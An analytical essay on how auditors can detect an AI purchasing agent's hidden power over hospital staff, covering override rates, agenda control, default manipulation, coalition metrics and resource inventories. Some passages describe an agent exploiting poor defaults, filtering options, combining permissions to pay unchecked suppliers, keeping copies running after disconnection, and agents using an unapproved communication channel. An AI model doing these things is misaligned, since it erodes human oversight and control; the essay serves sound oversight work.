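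The override rate may also fall gradually as people settle into a relationship. Samuel and Zelditch (1986), in *Expectations, Shared Awareness, and Power*, suggest that the same rewards and penalties produce more compliance over time, while open threats, promises and statements of preference become rarer. They admit that these claims are intuitions from their own observations, which their theory is meant to explain. A falling override rate could therefore mean better work, less attentive supervisors or, if Samuel and Zelditch are right, supervisors who have learned which objections are not worth making.

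### Whether a predictable threat counts as power

Mueller's argument in *Power and Profit in Hierarchical Organisations* conflicts with the idea that the expected disruption gives the agent power. He imagines a gunman who demands a man's wallet. If the man is certain that the gunman will shoot unless he gets the wallet, as he would be if the gunman were a programmed robot, Mueller says the gunman has no real power. The man chooses between living without his wallet and dying with it, and the robot merely carries out its program. For Mueller, the gunman can command the man only if the man is unsure what the gunman will do. On this view, a purchasing system that always caused the same delay after a rejection would have no power over the manager.

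This seems wrong as an account of control over outcomes, because without the robot the man would have kept his wallet. Bachrach and Baratz come close to reversing Mueller's condition, since they hold that a threat works only if the person threatened believes the other party would carry it out. In their example, a famous general may ignore the president's instructions if he thinks the president lacks the will to use his powers. Uncertainty also makes no difference in the model if the manager goes by averages. She would respond the same way to a disruption that is certain and costs 6 as to a 60 percent chance of one costing 10.

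Mueller's argument raises the question of who holds the power. In another version of his example, a coin toss decides which of two men with known, programmed responses gets the gun. He says any power there belongs to whoever tosses the coin. Similarly, if the agent's vendor decides how long an order is delayed after a rejection, much of the power over the manager may belong to the vendor. An assessor should therefore find out whether the expected disruption changes the manager's decisions and who could make that disruption larger or smaller.

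### Changing the expected cost

The most direct way to distinguish deference from agreement is to make objecting cheap and see whether people object more. For a month, the hospital could keep an experienced buyer on call to place any order within an hour, so that rejecting a draft would no longer delay anything. If this fallback reduces the manager's expected cost to zero, her new override rate equals q, the share of drafts she would gain from changing. The assessor can then work out the cost she used to expect:

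c = 10(1 − old rate / new rate)

If her objection rate rises from 2 to 20 percent, she had been withholding objections to 18 of every 100 drafts and acting as if an objection carried a penalty of 9. If the rate stays at 2 percent, fear of disruption probably wasn't keeping it low.

The calculation works only if the manager believes in the fallback, because her decisions depend on the cost she expects, not the actual cost. One announcement may not convince her, so the buyer should handle a few rejected drafts before the count begins. The fallback also has to remove the whole cost. Suppose the true values are q = 0.20 and c = 9, and the buyer only halves the cost because the manager still has to fill in a long form. Her rate will rise to 11 percent, and an assessor who treats that rate as q will miss almost half of the drafts she would have liked to change.

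The drafts must stay comparable. An agent that learns from rejections may start drafting differently in the second week, so the hospital should freeze the agent's instructions and memory for the month. Putting the weeks with and without the buyer in random order would guard against seasonal changes in what the wards need.

The rate would also stay at 2 percent with a buyer standing by if the manager had stopped reading the drafts. An unchanged rate is therefore evidence of agreement only if she is paying attention. The assessor can check this by planting drafts with known errors.

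When the hospital can't arrange a fallback, it may be able to use existing records as a rough substitute. A two-day delay matters much more for a product with three days of stock left than for one with six weeks. If the manager rejects 1 percent of urgent drafts and 8 percent of the others, she may be letting urgent ones through to avoid the delay. This comparison assumes the agent drafts both kinds of order equally well, which may not be true if urgent orders are mostly repeats of familiar products.

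Sometimes an organization can't build a fallback because it no longer has the necessary knowledge. Mueller describes an example from Michel Crozier's study of a French industrial monopoly. The women who operated the machines had a daily quota and had to work harder to make up for breakdowns. Only the mechanics knew how to repair the machines, which gave them power over the operators. It also left the supervisors with no real control over the mechanics, despite having more formal authority. Operators who tried to fix their own machines got a severe scolding, and blueprints kept disappearing from the factory. The clashes between supervisors and mechanics were over whether supervisors could sometimes do repairs.

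The supervisors were in effect asking for a fallback, and the mechanics had good reason to resist. An assessor at the hospital should ask who could still place orders by hand, where the supplier contracts are, and whether anyone but the agent can read its stock records. If the hospital can't put together a working substitute even for a month, the manager is probably right to expect a high cost. That dependence gives the agent, or whoever controls it, latent power, even though the hospital hasn't been able to run the test.

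### Changing what one side wants

Another test is to change what one party wants and see whether the other party's behavior follows. If the two agree only by coincidence, their behavior will diverge when one of them changes its mind. Lukes and Haglund mention the Taliban, whose interests were consistent with those of the United States until, in the terms of Barry's theory, their luck ran out.

Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) applied this reasoning to Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and antitrust agency. Congress seldom held oversight hearings and paid little attention to such agencies' budgets and appointments, so critics concluded that the agencies did as they pleased. Weingast and Moran pointed out that an obedient agency would produce the same record. Congress could reward it through its budget, influence appointments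 early on, and keep hearings in reserve for agencies that got out of hand. The better these incentives worked, the fewer hearings Congress would hold.

They therefore looked at whether the FTC's choice of cases changed with the preferences of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those preferences with ratings of each senator by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. The ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of the FTC's cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law protecting small businesses.

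After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members had served on it before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted some of the FTC's best-known investigations. Many people thought Congress was finally regaining control of the agency, but Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had been doing what the old subcommittee wanted and couldn't quickly drop its existing cases when the new members arrived.

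That explanation is plausible, but the study is a weaker test than it first appears. The estimates stop in 1976, just before the largest change in preferences, so they don't show how the mix of cases responded to it. Weingast and Moran also attribute both the quiet years and the open clash to control, which risks treating every record as evidence of it. A mix of cases that stayed the same when the subcommittee changed could have counted against their explanation.

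The political scientist Terry Moe criticized the study in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, part of an archive of graduate students' notes that does not vouch for their accuracy, he argued that an agency answers to several groups, including the White House, other parts of Congress and factions among its own staff. The FTC had long been a source of jobs for political supporters. After a critical report by Nader, President Nixon appointed two successive chairmen who dismissed those employees and turned the agency into an active defender of consumers. Congress mostly went along, though some members resisted.

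If Moe is right, the subcommittee's preferences and the FTC's cases could have moved together partly because of Nixon. In March's example of the same problem, the premiers of Hungary and Romania may appear to act in step, but that doesn't show that either influences the other. In 1955 the obvious explanation was that both answered to Moscow.

Moe also thought that the statistics were spurious. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) presented the test more formally, but Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran* mentions serious problems with the statistics in that version and a new analysis in 1986. The FTC case is therefore more useful as an example of how to design such a test than as proof that Congress controlled the agency.

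Moe also questions whether the feared reaction makes sense. Threatening to cut an agency's budget is a poor way for Congress to influence an agency that enforces a law too little, because with less money the agency would enforce the law even less. An assessor who suspects deference should check that the other party could and would carry out the reaction people supposedly fear.

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by changing one thing at a time, in randomly chosen weeks or wards. Suppose the finance director asks the manager to favor gloves that take up less storage space, and nobody tells the agent. If the agent has been adapting to the manager, she should reject more drafts than usual at first, then fewer as the agent learns, and orders would then follow her new preference. If she defers to the agent, she may go on signing drafts for the bulkier gloves.

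The assessor can also change the agent's instructions so that it favors a safe product the manager had earlier ranked low. If she rejects the new drafts, she still has control over that choice. If the orders change and she doesn't object, she may be deferring to the agent or not reading the drafts. The test uses a product she ranked low because a manager who doesn't care which of two brands she gets will accept either, so her approval would be little evidence of the agent's power over her.

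### Looking for wrong expectations

People who adjust to what they expect a powerful party to want sometimes guess wrong, and their mistakes are useful evidence of power that was otherwise hidden. Bachrach and Baratz call these cases misanticipated reactions. Someone reluctantly does what he thinks another person wants, then learns that he misread the other person's wishes or that the other person never meant to punish him. His discovery reveals deference that was missing from the record.

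At the hospital, a temporary manager who hasn't heard about the delays might reveal that the fear of them was mistaken by rejecting 15 drafts in her first week. If the orders still arrive on time, her predecessor may have been deferring to avoid a danger that did not exist. If a ward runs out of gloves, the danger was real. However, she may also reject drafts because she doesn't yet know what the wards need.

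People correct underestimates of an AI system's power much faster than overestimates. A manager who expects overruling the agent to cost 2 when it actually costs 8 will overrule it often and soon find out. One who expects it to cost 10 when it actually costs 2 will never overrule it, so she will never learn that she was wrong. Exaggerated beliefs about an AI system's power can therefore last for years if nobody tests them.

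The manager may not have formed such a belief from her own experience. Samuel and Zelditch list other ways expectations arise: someone else describes the powerful party, people generalize from similar parties they have dealt with, or they absorb a tradition. She may have heard about a bad week at another hospital, or the vendor's salesman may have told her what happens to customers who switch the agent off.

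A planned drill can test whether people are right about what would happen without the agent. Before switching the agent off for a day, the hospital asks the manager and the wards to write down how many orders they expect to be late and by how long. Afterward, it compares their predictions with what happened. If the manager predicted forty late orders and there were three, the agent's influence over her depends largely on a mistaken belief, and publishing the result could end that influence. However, one day is too short to reveal some problems, because staff can cope for a day, but not a month, by using up stock or postponing difficult orders.

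### Who moved first, and what people dropped

When people anticipate what an agent will do, the order of events is a misleading guide to who influenced whom. Suppose that on Monday the manager gives up her plan to buy washable gowns because she expects the agent to flag them as too expensive, and on Tuesday the agent drafts an order for disposable ones. Her decision comes first in the log, so the agent appears to have merely followed her.

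The assessor has to look further back, to whatever created the expectation. March acknowledges this problem in a footnote about a president's announcement that appears to influence a congressman. The congressman may have prompted the announcement by doing something earlier, a possibility March sets aside for the moment. In the case of the gowns, the expectation may come from a warning the agent attached to a similar order in the spring.

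Even a complete history may not identify a single starting point, because the agent learns from the manager's approvals while she learns what to expect from its drafts. March borrows the engineering term "closed loop" for such a system, in which a variable's effects can be traced back to the variable itself. The loop is easier to break with software, because the hospital can run a copy of the agent that has never seen the manager's approvals and compare its drafts with those of the agent in use. Large differences would suggest that the agent has been adapting to her. If the drafts are nearly the same, either she has adapted to the agent or the two agreed from the start.

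March describes a method from the sociologist Fred Strodtbeck that could help separate these explanations. Two people privately answer a series of questions that each have only two possible answers, then agree on a joint answer wherever they differed. The share of disagreements that each person wins indicates who has more influence. The manager and the copy of the agent could separately choose between two products for each of 100 orders. If they differ on 30 orders and the hospital would ordinarily buy the agent's choice in 27 of them, the manager has been giving way. March warns that this index assumes all the decisions matter equally.

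The remaining evidence has to come from the people themselves, and the wording of the question matters. When an interviewer asked Crowe how often someone had forced a change, he searched his memory for reversals and found one. A better question would have been which moves the office had considered and dropped, and why. Bachrach and Baratz's conditions for an effective threat suggest follow-up questions. What did the manager think the agent or its vendor expected of her? What did she think would happen if she refused? Would that have been worse for her than giving in, and did she believe it would really happen?

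Memory is unreliable, so it would be better for her to answer at the time. For a month, she could score each draft from 0 to 10 for how much she would gain by changing it, before deciding whether to approve it. If she approves nearly every draft that she scores below 6 and rejects nearly every draft that she scores above 6, she is acting as if the drawbacks of objecting outweigh any gain below about 6. This estimate doesn't depend on the model's assumption that her gains are evenly spread. If she scores every draft 0, that would suggest she agrees with them, provided that she read them and answered honestly.

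The manager may not score orders honestly if she worries that admitting she approved dozens she disliked will make her look weak or careless, so the assessor should collect the scores in confidence. Scoring may also change what she does, but a sudden rise in rejections once she starts would suggest that she had been letting objections pass. The scores will miss any preference she has already given up, such as a wish for washable gowns that she abandoned two years ago.

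## Testing whether the AI system controls which options are considered

If asked, a manager can say that she once wanted washable gowns and gave up on them, but she can't report a wish she never formed because no draft, catalog or meeting brought them to her attention. Even if she judges every draft freely and carefully, with no fear of delays, the purchasing agent may have determined what the wards wear by leaving out one product.

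### Issues that never come up

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied who got their way in New Haven's decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. Lukes reports that Dahl found mostly different people prevailed in each area, so no single elite ran the city. Dahl also thought that any dissatisfied group was almost certain to find a spokesman among the politicians. Lukes objects that Dahl had studied only groups that got a hearing, not those that tried and failed to get one.

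Bachrach and Baratz had made a similar criticism in "Two Faces of Power", the year after Dahl's book appeared. According to Stone (2006), they wanted to describe a basic feature of politics, not to defend the rival school, which identified local elites by reputation. Researchers who study only decisions will miss the issues that never reached one.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963) say a non-decision occurs when prevailing values, accepted rules, power relations between groups or instruments of force keep a grievance from becoming an issue that someone has to decide. They distinguish this from deciding not to act. If a council debates a smoke ordinance and votes it down, the minutes record that decision, but there is no such record if nobody mentions smoke.

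One example comes from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances. They kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals. No official had ruled against them or even heard their grievances.

The purchasing log has the same gap. Each row records a draft, so a product the agent never drafts has no row. The approval rate and any other figure computed from the log cover only what the agent chose to put forward.

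### Whether the claim can be wrong

Critics replied that nobody can observe something that didn't happen. Lukes quotes Nelson Polsby, who pointed out that every event has infinitely many alternatives and asked which of them a researcher should count. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in the community wanted and did not get, but not outcomes that an outside observer thinks they should have wanted.

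Wolfinger (1971) argued in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* that the data needed to study nondecisions were hard or impossible to get and would not support sensible conclusions about power anyway. Suppose an assessor predicts that wards short of money will ask for washable gowns, but they don't. The agent may have kept the idea from them, or the prediction may have been wrong because nurses dislike washing gowns. Wolfinger saw no way to tell which of two such explanations was correct.

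Wolfinger also complained that the concept of a non-decision kept expanding. By 1970, Bachrach and Baratz were defining it as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger remarked that, under this definition, a decision-maker seems to make a non-decision every time he wins. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz even counted a business association's warm support for racial integration as a non-decision because, they argued, it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided. If both supporting a cause and opposing it can be non-decisions, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the claim that one had occurred.

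Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, cited the philosopher Karl Popper on falsifiability, the requirement that a theory be open to refutation. The dispute continued in 1975, when *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* replied to a criticism by Geoffrey Debnam.

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection in 1963. They conceded that a non-decision is invisible but argued that researchers can observe both the suppressed grievance and the rules and values that suppress it. They also expected that if the grievance did emerge, its opponents would probably use those rules openly and deliberately against the people who raised it. A hospital could watch for this. For example, if a nurse formally requests washable gowns and the agent returns the request because it lacks a product code that no other request needed, the hospital has a record of the obstacle.

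Lukes adds that power may have been exercised even if that is hard to show. He asks for a reason to expect that people would otherwise have acted differently, and an account of how the powerful party prevented it. These requirements are reasonable and address much of Wolfinger's complaint, provided that the assessor states both the reason and the account before looking at the results. The critics are right about the looser versions of the claim, because an assessor who would find agenda control whatever the wards did hasn't tested for it.

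Polsby's standard is too narrow for the hospital because it leaves out options that people would have wanted if they had known about them. An assessor can address his concern about outsiders' opinions by showing people the missing option and recording whether they choose it.

### Gary and East Chicago

Wolfinger mentions Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparing places might reveal what had failed to happen in one of them. Matthew Crenson published such a comparison the same year in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution*, which asked why some American cities took up dirty air as a political issue much later than others.

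As Lukes describes the study, Crenson first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the makeup of the population fully explained the differences. He then compared two neighboring Indiana cities with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to control air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't act until 1962. One company, US Steel, had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its ordinance, no strong party organization.

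Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep pollution from coming up as an issue for years, without the company doing anything. When activists finally raised it, executives agreed that it was terrible but took no position. One activist thought an open fight might have achieved something.

Crenson then tested these ideas using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution made less headway as an issue where industry was thought to be powerful and where industry said nothing about it. A strong party organization generally held the issue back too, but helped it where industry was thought to be powerful. Crenson's explanation was that such a party would try to buy industry's influence.

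The comparison meets Lukes's two requirements better than most. We can safely assume that people would rather not breathe polluted air, and East Chicago shows what a similar city did without a single dominant employer. Lukes notes, however, that the assumption holds only if cleaner air did not mean fewer jobs, and people in a company town may have feared losing jobs most.

The two cities also differed in both industry and party organization, so the pair alone can't show which mattered. The 51 cities help with this, but cause and effect could be reversed in the finding about silence, since a company has little reason to comment on an issue that nobody has raised. When people hold back because of what they expect a company to do, its reputation is part of the cause and belongs in the data. Crenson could therefore use reputation without repeating the error that critics of elite theory had attacked,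 which, in Merelman's summary, was to assume that a reputation for power guarantees control.

Crenson also found that issues can crowd each other out. Where business and industrial development was a local concern, dirty air tended to get little attention. An AI system could have the same effect without keeping anything off the agenda. If the purchasing agent fills every monthly meeting with forty small price changes, the gowns may stay on the agenda but never get discussed. So an assessor should record how the meeting's time was spent as well as what was on the agenda.

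### A proposer whose every draft is approved

Even when an issue comes up, a party with sole control over which proposal people vote on can gain a lot. Political scientists usually credit the standard model of this to Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal.

Suppose the hospital will buy no new infusion pumps unless the manager approves an order. She would like 4 pumps, and the further an order is from 4, the worse it is for her. She can approve or reject the agent's draft but can't change the number, and she doesn't expect another draft. Like the president deciding whether to veto a spending bill, she will accept anything no further from her ideal than the default. The default here is 0 pumps, so she will approve any order up to 8.

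An agent whose settings favor 10 pumps will draft an order for 8, the most the approver will accept. An agent whose settings favor 4, the number she wants, will draft an order for 4. The approval rate is 100 percent in both cases, but the first agent's order leaves her no better off than if the hospital had bought no pumps.

If the default is d, the manager's ideal is m and the agent's ideal is a, with d below m and a at or above m, then

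agent's draft = the smaller of a and 2m − d

The agent's advantage depends on how bad the default is for the manager, so changing her alternatives changes what an agent that wants 10 can get:

| What the manager can fall back on | Draft from an agent that wants 10 | Draft from an agent that wants 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No pumps | 8 | 4 |
| A standing order for 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A standing order for 3 | 5 | 4 |
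| No standing order, but a buyer's rival draft for 3 | 5 | 4 |
| The right to change the number herself | 4 | 4 |

The rival draft works like a better default, because the manager now compares the agent's draft with 3 pumps instead of none. The buyer and the agent may both adjust their drafts to win her approval. If the buyer wants fewer than 4 pumps and the agent wants more, each can beat the other by moving closer to 4, until both offer 4. If both want 10, neither has a reason to undercut the other and both can offer 8, which is why a second copy of the same AI system is a poor rival.

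This lets the assessor test for something the approval rate can't show. The hospital sets up a standing order for 3 pumps, tells the agent, and checks the agent's next draft orders. If they fall from 8 pumps to 5, the agent had been using the poor default to get a larger order. If they stay at 4, the agent's aims probably match the manager's on this point.

A small improvement in the default may not change what the agent drafts. An agent that wants 6 pumps will draft 6 whether the default is 0, 1 or 2, and will come down to 5 only when the default reaches 3. The agent may also not reason about the default. If it has only learned that the manager signs orders for 8, it will keep drafting 8 after the change, and she will start rejecting them. Those rejections are also evidence, because they show that she had accepted 8 only because the old default was worse.

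An agent that sets the order of votes can sometimes control the outcome even when every option is considered. Suppose three ward heads choose between glove makers A, B and C by voting on two of them, then voting between the winner and the remaining maker. The first ward head ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If the ward heads vote for what they prefer in each round, C wins when the agent schedules A against B first, A wins when it starts with B against C, and B wins when it starts with A against C. The assessor can detect this by holding a vote on each of the three pairs. If one maker beats both others, the order doesn't matter.

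### Counting who can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, 2026) offers a more general way to track such shifts. Its model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision. The central idea is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a choice if its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any member.

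Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe three ways AI can reduce people's collective control. People may lose their roles in decisions, AI systems may gain such roles, or AI systems may shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

A hypothetical hospital purchasing committee shows how these differ. It has five members and decides by majority, so it has ten minimal coalitions of three members each. If the hospital gives one seat to an AI system, only four of the ten consist entirely of people. With two AI seats the number falls to one, and with three it falls to zero. The size of a minimal coalition stays at three throughout, so an assessor who tracked only size would see no change. If the hospital instead abolishes two seats and leaves three people, the size falls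 to two, but every minimal coalition still consists entirely of people.

Now suppose that five people keep all five seats, but the agent chooses three of the nine glove suppliers for them to vote on. Under the voting rule, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three people each. But even all five members together can't choose one of the other six suppliers unless they can reopen the list. To capture agenda control, the assessor has to count coalitions over all nine suppliers, which requires knowing about the six that the agent left out.

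Using the metrics also requires knowing how the committee actually decides. Five members who vote unanimously a hundred times could be using majority rule or requiring unanimity, or four of them could be following the fifth. Only disagreements can show which groups are decisive, and some groups may never have disagreed with the rest.

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An assessor would still need to check who belongs to it, because a manager who decides everything alone also fits that description. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters. This would protect the committee's place in those coalitions, but the AI system could still filter the list of options the committee considers.

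In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes a threshold at which AI has shaped all the options people see, and says people would then no longer be in charge. The hospital has already passed this threshold because the agent writes every draft, but an agent with the same goals as the manager would leave the orders as she would have chosen them. Trends are a better guide, and Boudreaux considers them more important than any single delegation. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. He and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" in June 2026, so for now the coalition metrics are better suited to structuring an investigation than to producing a score.

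### Drafting options without the agent

The most direct test of agenda control is to have someone else draw up the options. For each of 50 orders, an experienced buyer lists five suitable products without seeing the agent's suggestions. The agent also lists five. An assistant combines the lists, removes duplicates and any sign of who suggested what, and the manager chooses.

Suppose the manager chooses a product missing from the agent's list in 15 of the 50 cases, or 30 percent. Two competent buyers' lists would also differ, so the assessor needs a second buyer to measure by how much. If the manager then chooses from the two buyers' combined lists, and 12 percent of the time she picks something missing from the first buyer's list, the agent's selection is changing roughly 18 more orders in every 100 than an ordinary buyer's would.

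The lists have to be the same length. In normal use, the agent names a single product, and even a good list of one will leave out the manager's favorite more often than a list of five. If the gap disappears when the agent lists five products, the one-product draft caused it, and the hospital can fix it by asking for more suggestions.

Using two buyers also helps with Polsby's problem of infinitely many alternatives, at least when the options can be counted, as suppliers can. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If each buyer independently finds six suppliers and four appear on both lists, the same method gives an estimated total of 6 × 6 / 4, or nine. An assessor can then estimate that the agent, which regularly offers products from one supplier, leaves out about eight. The estimate will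 be too low if both buyers rely on the same catalog.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A buyer who has worked beside the agent for two years may have memorized its list, and a second AI system may draw on the same supplier database. The hospital could bring in a buyer from another hospital that has never used the agent. Each person should also write the list before seeing any suggestions. When Boudreaux uses AI, he sets out his own ideas first because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him.

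### Looking at what the agent discarded

A hospital can require its software agent to log each product it finds, whether it passes the product on, and, if not, why. Nobody had such a record of the issues that residents of Gary had thought of and dropped. The log removes part of Wolfinger's objection that the data are unobtainable.

The assessor can't tell from the log whether the omissions mattered, since most discarded products deserve to be discarded. To find out, the assessor can put one discarded product, chosen at random, back into each shortlist and record how often the manager chooses it. A low rate can still mean that the agent often drops products she would have chosen. Suppose the agent usually discards eight products and the manager chooses the restored one in 4 of 100 orders. A random draw finds any particular discarded product only an eighth of the time. If she never prefers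 more than one of the eight to the products on the shortlist, then in about 32 of the 100 orders the agent dropped a product she would have chosen. The assessor should therefore report the number of discarded products along with the rate, or restore all of them for a smaller set of orders.

The assessor also needs to check the recorded reasons. If the agent says it dropped a supplier because of late deliveries, the assessor can run a copy of the agent, changing only that supplier's delivery record to a clean one. If the copy still drops the supplier, late deliveries were not the deciding reason.

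The log won't include products that the agent never looked for. An agent that always searches for "disposable gowns" will have no washable ones to discard. The agent's search terms, the databases it is allowed to consult and its vendor's instructions therefore also belong in the record. They may show that the vendor or a wholesaler controls the list. The vendor may not know that its software drops small suppliers, but in Lukes's view it could still be exercising power. He thinks a drug company can exercise power over the public through a danger it failed to discover, so long as it could have found out.

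An agent that leaves nothing out can still control the order or prominence of options. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) gives as examples which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen and which cases rise to the top of an investigator's queue. The paper treats AI's ability to forecast events and act in advance as a new kind of power, but it is conceptual and reports no measurements. For ranked lists, at least, an assessor doesn't need this new category, because the effect of position is easy to measure.

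The hospital can show the manager three acceptable brands in random order. Each brand is equally likely to be listed first, so if position makes no difference, she should choose the first one about a third of the time, even if some brands are better than others. If she chooses the first one in 60 of 90 purchases instead of 30, its position accounts for about 30 extra choices. An agent that normally decides the order has that much influence over her choice among acceptable brands. It may have less influence over whether she chooses a product she dislikes.

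### Taking the agent away at random

The tests so far begin with an order that somebody has decided to place, so they can miss issues that nobody has raised. To find such issues, the assessor can compare what people bring up with and without the agent present. Without the agent, people have no drafts to respond to, whereas in the earlier fallback test they still had drafts but lost nothing by objecting to them.

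Suppose the hospital picks 12 of 24 weeks at random and has buyers handle purchasing without the agent in those weeks. The assessor counts requests for kinds of product that the hospital doesn't already buy, and finds 3 in the weeks with the agent and 15 in the weeks without it. If the agent made no difference and the requests were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The requests may not be independent, since one nurse could have sent ten of them, so the assessor should also count how many people and wards made them.

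The increase could have other causes. Without the agent, wards may run short of familiar products and ask for anything that will do, so the hospital should separately count requests that mention a shortage. Buyers may also prompt suggestions just by talking to the wards. The increase would then show that the wards had lacked these conversations, whatever the agent put on its lists.

A week may be too short for people to think of alternatives they haven't considered in years. Lukes suggests looking at how people behave in "abnormal times", when the pressure on them has lifted, and mentions the Czechs in 1968. He considers such evidence instructive but not conclusive. For the hospital, longer breaks in a few randomly chosen wards would be more informative than scattered weeks. It would be even better to introduce the agent to wards in random order over a year, so that the assessor can compare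 wards that have it with those that don't yet, while everyone still remembers how purchasing used to work.

An agent can control the agenda even if removing it changes nothing, because something else may exclude the same option. Lukes discusses cases in which two parties each do enough to produce an outcome, so removing either one makes no difference. For example, the agent may leave out washable gowns while a regional contract also rules them out. Removing only the agent then changes nothing, and neither does suspending only the contract if the agent keeps drafting from its old list. The assessor would have to test all four combinations, with and without the agent and with and without the contract. If requests or orders for washable gowns appear only when both are gone, each was enough to keep them out, and a hospital that renegotiates its contract will still need to change the agent.

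## Counting resources and computing what could be done with them

The tests described so far depend on somebody behaving differently, such as a manager who objects more often or a ward that asks for a new product. They can't find a login that the purchasing agent has never used and the hospital has forgotten. To find that kind of latent power, an assessor can list what the agent holds or calculate what it could bring about, even if the agent hasn't done anything yet.

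### Listing what the agent holds

A resource measure starts with an inventory. For the purchasing agent, the inventory would cover its permissions in the hospital's systems, the passwords and access keys it can read, the money it can spend or commit, the computing power it can use, and the number of copies running at once. The hospital should build the list from its own account records, because the vendor's description won't include a login that a technician added after installation.

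Permissions can matter more in combination than separately. Permission to add a supplier and permission to approve invoices under $500 are each fairly harmless if someone else holds the other. An agent with both could pay a supplier that nobody at the hospital has checked. Forty permissions make 780 pairs, so an assessor would probably start with the pairs that involve money or new accounts.

Other entries add less power than their size suggests. Twice the computing power may let the agent write twice as many drafts, but it doesn't increase how many the manager can read in a day. If the suppliers' site allows only one session at a time, ten copies that share a login can place no more orders than one copy. An inventory can also understate power. If copies in 200 hospitals all favor the same glove maker, together they could affect its prices, although each hospital's inventory lists only one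 copy.

An inventory can also be wrong. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents in the previous month's attack on the AI company Hugging Face had a communication channel that their operators had not approved. An assessor should therefore compare the inventory with the agent's network traffic.

### Why holdings are not power

Even a correct inventory doesn't show how much control its items give. Voting is a clear example because the rules are exact. Suppose three hospitals are choosing a joint glove supplier. They have 50, 49 and 1 votes, in proportion to their spending, and a supplier needs 51 to win. An AI agent casts the smallest hospital's vote.

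The first hospital can win with either of the others, and all three can win together. The second and third have only 50 votes between them, so they can't win without the first. The Banzhaf index counts how often a winning coalition would lose if a given member left. The first hospital is essential in all three winning coalitions and each of the others is essential in one, which makes five cases. Their shares of the voting power are therefore 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The agent has 1 percent of the votes and 20 percent of the voting power, the same voting power as the hospital with 49 votes.

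Moving a single vote changes the result completely:

| Votes held | Banzhaf shares |
|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 49, 49, 2 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 51, 49, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |

The Shapley-Shubik index ranks the hospitals the same way but gives somewhat different numbers for the same votes. In Riker's account, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member who first brings it up to the quota casts the deciding vote. Three hospitals can join in six orders. The first hospital casts the deciding vote in four of them and the others in one each, so the shares are 67, 17 and 17 percent.

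Neither index accounts for who is willing to work with whom. If the two large hospitals are rivals and never vote together, the only coalition that can win is the first hospital with the smallest. The agent's one vote is then needed for every decision, and the hospital with 49 votes has no influence.

Few resources come with rules as exact as a voting quota. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin discusses what he calls the paradox of unrealized power, in which a party with great resources fails to get its way against one with few. He prefers the explanation that resources useful for one purpose may be useless for another, over the explanation that the stronger party lacked the skill or the will to use what it had. He compares this to holding an excellent bridge hand in a game of poker. Planes with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but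 they were no help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

A resource can even become a liability. Baldwin points out that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. Similarly, if the finance department inspects every account that can spend more than $50,000, the purchasing agent may get fewer unwelcome orders through with a $60,000 limit than with a $40,000 limit.

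Baldwin's remedy is to specify who is trying to get whom to do what before deciding what counts as a resource. Nobody can say whether an architect has enough materials without knowing if the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral. An assessor might ask what the agent would need to get its preferred gloves ordered over the manager's objection, and separately what it would need to keep running after the hospital decided to disconnect it. The login to the suppliers' site would help it get the gloves ordered, and copies on outside computers would help it keep running.

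The list of situations to consider could be endless. Baldwin quotes Harold and Margaret Sprout, who suggest leaving out those too remote to justify attention, such as a war between Canada and the United States. This is generally sensible but risky when looking for unseen power, because people haven't checked the situations they dismiss as remote. The assessor should at least record which situations the inventory leaves out.

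Money is more versatile than most resources, but counting it isn't enough either. In *Power and Social Exchange* (1978), Baldwin argues that nobody can say whether a person is "willing" to do something unless they know the price. A $20,000 budget would buy gloves from any of the nine suppliers, but it probably wouldn't get a pharmacist to sign an order she thought unsafe.

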